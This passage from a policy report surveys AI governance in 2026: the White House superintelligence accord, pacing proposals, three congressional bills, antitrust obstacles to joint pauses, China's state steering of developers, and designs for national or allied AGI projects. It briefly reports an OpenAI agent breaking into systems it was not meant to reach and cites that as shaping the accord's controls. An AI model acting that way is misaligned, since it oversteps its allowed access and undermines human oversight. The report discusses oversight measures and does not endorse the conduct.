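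Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him the same day. Trump said no, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the companies to police themselves without asking permission or forming a cartel. Anthropic, which had refused to accept as much government control as the Pentagon demanded in their dispute, now wanted more government involvement than the president would provide.

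### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology executives for lunch at the White House. Six of them signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

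The accord has four layers. On 3 December, Trump's officials and the six companies agreed on dates for them, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
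| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and auditors | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) points out that the text also leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police each other. Little in the accord was new to the companies. President Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group in 2023, and several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to admit independent evaluators.

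It was a bigger change for the administration. Trump had dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as a hoax, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

The break-ins clearly shaped the accord's wording, since its first layer covers models that hack or stray into other systems. They explain its timing less well, because OpenAI's disclosure had been public for two months and Trump had rejected a slowdown only two weeks before. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and Eastland cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI. The break-ins probably led to a response because they had become an election issue.

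That response was weaker than the one to Mythos, and it deepened none of the six forms of state involvement. Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA a role, came 56 days after Mythos. About ten weeks after OpenAI's July disclosure, Trump had signed only a pledge that committed no public money and gave officials no new access to any model. The auditors will work for the companies that hire them.

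Part of the reason may be that the state had less to gain. The NSA could use Mythos to search foreign networks for weaknesses, while an agent that attacks the wrong target is useless. Officials may also have thought the companies should fix their own sloppy testing.

### What followed the accord

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of four officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due in February 2027.

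*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The study will cover cybersecurity, biological risks, and control of the models and accountability for them. Sacks, a critic of outside safety assessments, co-chairs the council and so will help produce the government's main safety assessment.

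Nothing published in October gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The task force can check whether companies meet the December dates, but it still can't punish a company that misses them. Yeni Şafak's *Trump announces AI committee, renames technology 'super intelligence'* reports that Trump had also spoken of a separate committee of "maybe 10 people" to watch over the industry. He has not publicly named any members.

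### Two essays on 30 November

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, asking Congress for much more than the accord contains. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

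Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. Amodei compares the longer, 90-day wait to a control rod in a reactor. It would allow at most about four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26, though training time would keep the real number lower. The wait would give people time to study a new model, but it wouldn't limit how much better each model is than the last, so a large jump could still happen.

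Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Sanders have a bill that would do so. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that evaluators at the companies are not getting full employee-like access because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. That is a decent reason to require the access by law.

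Altman and Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" hours after Amodei proposed a wait, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues exactly what its makers intend, might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. Their proposal would cap AI capabilities, whereas Amodei's would slow their growth.

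### Three bills

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would let the government block dangerous models, let states keep stricter laws, and create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
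| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | No advanced model without prior approval | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
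| Pace | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulators can cap the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development |

The MONITOR Act would make permanent roughly what the administration did informally in the summer of 2026, when the Commerce Department cleared Anthropic's models for release. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having evaluators test a model before the developer used it internally, a stage that Executive Order 14409 doesn't cover. It would also let regulators require human oversight of AI research, which in effect would let them ban full automation. That would give the government statutory power to direct a company's decisions, one of the six forms of involvement.

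The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Most of it would take effect 18 months after passage, although the power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost immediately. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow about 23-fold in the 18 months between passage and the main provisions taking effect.

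This legislation did not originate with the break-ins. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the week OpenAI's break-out made news (Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026). But it grew out of a draft package they had released on 4 June, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That package would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Trahan's revised bill drops that approach, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

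The accidents and the election have made stronger terms politically possible, but passing them would require Republican votes. Wiblin calculates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. They would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republicans in the House.

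### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry steers its regulator for its own benefit. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, says capture would let companies that can afford large legal teams write the rules and shut newcomers out. He adds that Amodei writes for pages about keeping AI under control but never discusses how to control the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

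Anthropic addresses the first point in the framework it published in June. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either have AI revenue above $500 million or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up would therefore be exempt until it was large. Amodei's reply to those who would leave safety to the companies is that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

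He also cites what Anthropic has given up, including at least six weeks on its next training run. But the company's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, which it described as a protection against theft of the model, before Amodei presented it as part of pacing. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the delay was restraint.

There is better evidence for a different kind of capture, in which a company asks for rules that are too easy on itself. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. In his essay six weeks later, Amodei opposed both broad limits on state laws and any weakening of companies' liability.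 Congress can guard against either kind of capture by writing the thresholds itself, and it has little reason to start from Anthropic's text.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause* that a joint pause looks like one of these, because rivals would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

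Better design doesn't solve the problem, because a pause works only if companies commit to it, check on each other and punish defectors, and each of those features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence either. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company that joined a pause would be taking a legal risk by relying on that.

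Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They claim that the four companies agreed to slow down and so gave paying customers less for their money. Huamani reports that they don't object to one company slowing down on its own, which would leave Anthropic's six-week delay lawful. But a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, since Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. Crowell & Moring warns that the accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards could also raise antitrust concerns.

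The government could remove the antitrust obstacle in several ways. Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks, according to Lawfare. Officials could also use the antitrust protection in the Defense Production Act, but they would have to tie a slowdown to national defence.

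A law that required developers to stop at set thresholds would solve most of the antitrust problem, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would work this way. An informal assurance from Ferguson, whose commission enforces antitrust law, would protect developers much less because it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages.

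## China and other states that direct or fund AI developers

The bills in Congress would let American officials block a dangerous model, a power Chinese officials have had since 2023. Chinese officials can also influence who invests in an AI company, which chips it buys and whether its researchers may go abroad. Private owners still control most of the leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, calls this arrangement "state steering" and argues that a government with so many ways to influence companies has little need to take them over.

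### How Beijing steers private companies

Before a developer offers a model to the public, it has to run a long set of tests, send the results to the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), and give officials accounts so they can try the model. It doesn't have to hand over the weights. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that approvals in 2023 were essentially licences, and that companies held models back for three to six months while regulators worked out the rules. The process has since become more like registration.

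Most of China's tests for AI models cover political content and social issues. None of the required tests covers hacking, so a Chinese model with Mythos's hacking abilities could pass under the rules as written. Sheehan expects regulators to add hacking tests, and they have already made one developer, MiniMax, add safeguards against writing malicious code. American testers do look for dangerous abilities, but they depend on companies to volunteer.

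The state also influences who gets computing power. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a national network meant to pool the capacity of public and private data centres, and finds that officials have allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently. In a technology park outside Beijing, the city government gives companies free computing worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Officials can also withhold chips. ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump said Beijing had mostly refused to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 because it wanted China to develop its own chips. The agency that supervises state-owned enterprises has pushed them to build computing capacity and adopt AI, which makes them customers and partners of the private developers.

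Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. American private investors put in $285 billion in 2025 alone. China has since added a national AI fund of $8.2 billion, set up in January 2025, and many local funds. In March 2025 an investment fund owned by the city of Hangzhou joined a funding round of over 1 billion yuan ($137 million) for Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai (HotNews.ro, *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*).

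Since early 2026 the Chinese government has also tried to keep companies and people from leaving. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. It also told the developers Moonshot AI and StepFun to refuse American investment unless they had approval, according to *China to curb US investment in tech companies* (The Indian Express). By May some founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms needed permission to travel abroad, as nuclear scientists have for years (The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some of them, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026). *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national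 security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that new rules that month also let the authorities stop people who endanger the country's industrial or technological security from leaving.

If the US government seized an AI developer, it could not stop the staff from joining a foreign rival. Beijing can make such moves very difficult, but ambitious engineers may respond by leaving China earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important.

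### DeepSeek, step by step

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and paid for it through his hedge fund. According to Fortune (2026), he refused outside money for years, until the company needed more computing capacity and wanted to offer its staff better benefits.

| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Public |
| May 2026 | Some staff need approval to travel abroad | Unnamed sources |
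| June 2026 | First outside investors buy in | Filings by two listed investors |
| June 2026 | A state fund gets votes that the other new investors don't | Unnamed sources |
| October 2026 | Second round of about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) | Unnamed sources |

The first round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), The Information reported. Most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights, and cannot sell for five years. Only the state's AI fund invested directly with voting rights, according to The Decoder (2026). Fortune had earlier named the state's chip fund as the lead investor. The two reports may describe largely the same investment, because the chip fund helped set up the AI fund.

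Nobody has published the size of the state fund's stake, but other figures limit how large it could be. Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan, which left roughly 30 billion for everyone else. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, disclosed that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a value of about 351 billion yuan, or US$52 billion. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* gives the figure in Singapore dollars. If everyone paid the same price, the state fund can't have bought more than about 9% in that round. It probably bought much less, since Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest outside backers.

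Tencent and CATL also led the October round, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part, so the state's combined share has probably grown.

The filings show that outsiders bought in and roughly what they paid. The special votes and the travel rules are well reported but unconfirmed, and DeepSeek has not commented on either. The claim that officials now choose DeepSeek's research goals is only an inference from the stake. Liang's statements to investors suggest otherwise. He said he would put basic research and human-level AI ahead of short-term profit and keep releasing open models, whereas China's leaders mostly talk about putting AI into factories, hospitals and schools.

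### What changed after Mythos

Mythos alarmed Beijing as well as Washington. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by July officials feared the United States might use Mythos against China, and that the commerce ministry had spent a month discussing export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model as risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (The Business Times) found that officials also resented that Anthropic denied China access for ordinary uses.

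On 16 October the government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure and require licences for the core technology of the strongest models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which would be enough:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training, the figure in Biden's revoked order
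- at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by then. The highest total was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Four models had passed the second threshold, which counts parameters. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they build very large models that use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, and a parameter count identifies such models better than an operation count does.

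The rules on models are still a draft, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get streamlined treatment such as automatic licences. That gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

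Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, and Tencent and Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of theirs, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft export ban is a likely reason but probably not the only one. Z.ai had reviewed a model for security and warned organizations about flaws in August, two months earlier, and Tencent's chief AI scientist said publicly that models were getting close to being able to do real harm.

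The October draft was partly a response to Mythos. The ministry justified the AI rules by citing the danger of attacks on infrastructure and government systems, and the state security minister had named the model a month earlier. But 17 of the 40 items concern solar power and biomedicine, where China wants to protect an industrial lead. The draft also requires registration when a foreign buyer gains control of the technology, which closely matches the Manus case. The limits on American capital and on travel fit Manus better than Mythos, since they guard against losing technology and do nothing about hacking.

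### Does China have a secret national project?

The Cairo Review essay notes that American analysts often treat Chinese labs as nationalized in all but name. There is some evidence of a deeper state project. In February, President Xi Jinping told entrepreneurs and officials at the park outside Beijing that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. An exhibition there includes chips designed for nuclear missiles. Officials restrict AI researchers' travel as they do nuclear scientists', and the state fund has voting rights in DeepSeek. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. So at least some people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously.

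A government that only wanted to stop private companies from losing their secrets would also restrict travel and foreign money, so these measures don't imply a secret project. The network for AI in science that China started in December 2025, a month after Trump launched the Genesis Mission, is a national project, but state media announced it and it serves more than 1,000 researchers (Mondo, *Kinezi pustili u rad AI megamrežu i pretekli Ameriku*).

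DeepSeek's fundraising is fairly strong evidence against a secret state project built around Chinese AI companies. A government running such a project through DeepSeek could have funded it directly, and would have been unlikely to let a luggage maker disclose the price in a filing. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, which lets rivals use them for free. A secret project would also need many chips, which would have to come from companies that are already short of them.

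The Chinese state has an incentive to leave AI developers in private hands. RAND attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private firms, with the state in a supporting role. The Cairo Review argues that developers do well because they have elite engineers, open research, paying customers and freedom to experiment, and that a takeover could drive off the people who make a lab valuable. It adds that there is no evidence of Chinese labs being deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. But Chinese military contracts are hard to see from outside, so the lack of evidence is a weak reason to think the labs aren't involved. The state arms maker Norinco has shown a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's model, but anyone can download that model, so the vehicle is little evidence that DeepSeek itself works with the military.

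*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the Genesis Mission, Trump's June order and his national security memorandum as steps by which Washington is drawing AI companies into its security system. The description is reasonable, but these policies still don't amount to a national project, and American analysts may be wrong to infer one from similar policies in China. China quite likely has a small classified programme in a military laboratory. That programme is unlikely to be training frontier models, though nobody outside can rule it out.

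### When Beijing might go further

The Cairo Review essay expects Beijing to consider harder measures under five conditions.

- A company or model becomes indispensable but resists state guidance, especially on military or security uses. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have done this, and none has refused the government as openly as Anthropic did.
- A model causes a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or political unrest that censors can't contain. Hackers have used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, but no incident on this scale inside China is known.
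- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten the supply of computing power.
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's. The essay calls this perhaps the most important condition, and Mythos came close to meeting it.
- The state loses control of computing, because labs rely on offshore data centres, foreign clouds or foreign owners. The April limits on American investors were partly a precaution against this.

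Even then, the essay predicts that Beijing would start with tighter licensing, compulsory access for officials, control of chip supplies and limits on foreign use of models, and would take formal ownership only if those measures failed. The October draft fits that prediction, although officials were already discussing export limits when the essay came out. China has used five of the six forms of involvement to some degree, from testing to direction of companies' decisions. It directs companies mainly on exports, investors and travel, and there is no good evidence that it tells them what to train.

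### States that pay for their own models

South Korea's government has twice reacted to a foreign AI system within weeks. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, and two days after the last game the government announced 1 trillion won (about $860 million) for AI over five years. In February 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the government promised to secure 10,000 advanced chips that year. Officials were already working on plans both times, so the foreign systems probably affected the speed and size of the programmes more than whether they happened.

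In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, to build Korean AI models from scratch. The goal was to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry offered 530 billion won (about $390 million) in support and planned to drop the weakest teams about every six months until two were left. Each team was to get about 500 advanced Nvidia chips at first and 1,000 or more later, compared with 100,000 for the planned Solstice machine at Argonne National Laboratory in the US.

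The ministry dropped Naver and NC AI in January 2026. Naver's model had used components from Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the rule on building from scratch and showed how hard it is to develop a model independently, even for one of Korea's strongest technology companies. SK Telecom's model had 519 billion parameters, LG's 236 billion and Upstage's about 100 billion. These are respectable open models, but the programme's entire budget is about a twentieth of DeepSeek's first funding round.

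The United Arab Emirates began with a state-run project. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest models that anyone could download. The institute trained the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 4% of the 10²⁶ threshold. The institute's later models have mostly been much smaller. Abu Dhabi has since spent far more on data centres and on shares in American developers, including OpenAI and xAI, so it has a financial interest in frontier AI but no frontier model of its own.

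Governments that fear dependence on foreign AI adopt different policies from those that fear a model's dangerous abilities. After Mythos, Washington wanted to test the model and decide who could use it, and it set aside no new money. Seoul and Abu Dhabi had no domestic model of that strength to test, so they paid for models or computing, while Japan put its money into the American Genesis Mission. The Fable 5 suspension in June 2026 gave all three governments good reason to worry about relying on American models. A programme on Korea's scale could give them a fallback for everyday work, but not a replacement for a model like Fable 5.

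## Proposals for a single national or allied AI project

South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are funding their own models or computing, on budgets far below those of the leading developers. Since 2024, several writers and one official commission have proposed that one government or a group of allies gather the best researchers and most of the computing power into a single, much larger project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. The proposals differ mainly in who would run the project and what would happen to today's leading companies. There is no public evidence that such a project exists.

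### Projects run from Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast popularized the Manhattan Project comparison, predicted a state project more than he designed one. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected officials in Washington to grow somber around 2026 or 2027 as they came to see AI as a decisive military technology. He predicted that the leading laboratories would agree, more or less voluntarily, to join cloud companies and the government in a venture that the national security agencies would control in practice. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He thought it would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. A prediction-market question, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, tests this forecast by requiring that at least 200 researchers have moved and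 that the project have spent a trillion dollars on computing.

Aschenbrenner was right that AI would frighten officials in 2026. But after Mythos they argued about who should test the model and who should have it, and no senior official has publicly proposed merging the developers. He also expected China to have launched a formidable AGI effort, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an early reply to Aschenbrenner, accepted his premises about spending, AGI and military importance but denied that a state takeover follows from them. The spending he predicted has so far arrived without a state takeover, though his forecast runs to the end of 2028.

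In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). The commission wanted multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the military's highest priority rating for the goods they need. It did not say who would run the programme. Two years later, Congress has created no such programme and has rejected even the $1.2 billion that the White House requested for the Genesis Mission.

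*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a government-run AGI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should run AGI development. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid the training of each new model. Staff would report to the leadership every quarter, each time the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency halt. An engineer who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue the case.

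Her proposal for urgent warnings borrows from CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also proposes independent auditing and risk estimates, a division that prepares for crises with rival states, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on how much research AI systems may do themselves.

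Several of these ideas have since appeared in proposals for private companies. The SAFE AI Act would let regulators order emergency halts and require human oversight of AI research, and Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a kind of checkpoint between models. A government could therefore get these safeguards without merging the developers, but it would need to pass a law, which might be harder than imposing rules on its own project.

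### Projects shared among allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the AI companies. It would start with a pilot, increase investment if the pilot went well, bring in the remaining frontier projects and finally negotiate with adversaries. The main reason to join would be access to advanced chips, which few companies make.

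Belfield assumes that progress depends on ever more computing, and he concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms broke that link. Events have weakened this assumption but not refuted it. Companies are spending as heavily on data centres as he expected, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the 10²⁶ operations he used to define a frontier model, so a partnership that controlled only the largest training runs would have missed them.

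*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, proposes that middle-sized economies pool computing, researchers and data without the United States or China, much as European states pooled money for the particle-physics laboratory CERN. The partnership would have a few core sites, because researchers work better in one place, and other computing centres spread among the members. Companies in the member states would license the shared models and adapt them for sale.

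The blueprint gives two reasons for middle powers not to rely on models built by others. The first is that a foreign provider could cut off service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. The second is its prediction that security agencies would press for the strongest open models to stay private. Also in 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model as China moved towards export limits.

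The case that middle powers can reach the frontier is weaker. The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the largest computing cluster $5.7 billion and then $20.6 billion. It warns that these figures are unreliable, and a developer needs many experiments besides its largest run. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had about one-fourteenth as much computing capacity as the United States. The blueprint also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as tied to countries outside the United States and China, but that includes people born elsewhere who have built careers in California, many of whom would be hard to recruit back. A partnership could still produce a good reserve model, which might be worth the money to governments that watched Fable 5 disappear.

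Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers a treaty organization with an American majority, modeled on Intelsat. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in the 1960s to own the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the United States 52% of the shares, and Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany 15% between them. The organization would hire one or more existing companies to build the models and pay for much larger training runs than they would attempt alone. Members would ban all other frontier training.

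The United States could decide most questions by itself, but releasing a model's weights, deploying it or changing its basic aims would take two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the 23% on offer to later investors, and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and the founders' consent would be the only check left in the voting rules.

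The plan also includes physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches in all of them. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking the model would take at least six founders. An American government willing to break the treaty could try to remove the switches on its own soil, but the other founders would probably notice. Forethought expects Washington to accept these limits mainly if it believes that a very rapid rise in AI ability is close. It thinks Washington is more likely to see AI as just a very big industry.

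Intelsat's history suggests that an international AGI project could take years to agree on permanent rules. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, negotiations on Intelsat's permanent rules began in 1969 and the rules took effect in 1973, so the AGI version would start under temporary rules. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also describes a convention for which the United States would stop frontier development for a month once AI crossed set thresholds, while governments drafted treaties. That is much less time than the four years Intelsat's permanent rules took.

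*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a worldwide project as one way to end a future treaty that restricts AI. The project would require perhaps unprecedented coordination and, if it succeeded, could become more powerful than any single member state.

| Design | Operator | Funder | Security | Existing companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A joint venture under the national security agencies | Congress and the companies | Core researchers at a secure site | Merge into the venture |
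| US-China commission, 2024 | Not specified | Congress | Not specified | Get multiyear contracts and first call on supplies |
| Belfield, 2024 | The United States, its allies and companies | The same partners | Training at heavily protected facilities | Join a pilot, then bring in their remaining projects |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | The US government, with a binding expert board | The US government | Plans for theft, sabotage and attack | Might have to accept contracts, and could lose access to chips |
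| Abecassis and colleagues, 2025 | Middle powers, through appointed managers | Members, in money, computing, data or staff | Computing on members' soil, under their own ownership | License and adapt the shared models |
| Forethought, 2026 | Companies under contract to a treaty organization | Member states and outside investors | Split, encrypted weights and kill switches | Compete for the contract, and can't train frontier models outside it |

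### What Manhattan-scale money would buy

In July 2025 Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, published Berg and Ho's estimate of how large a model a national project could train if it had the budget of its famous predecessors. The Manhattan Project's peak share of American output, 0.4%, would have been $122 billion a year in 2025, and NASA's share at the height of Apollo, 0.8%, would have been $244 billion. At the higher figure, with three years of spending, the calculation runs:

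0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

The estimate assumes that 80% of the money buys hardware. In the first year each dollar buys chips that perform 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and in each later year it buys 30% more. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips average 40% of their rated speed. The calculation includes a final factor of two because training can use less precise numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. Spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project would give half as much computation, about 6 × 10²⁸ operations.

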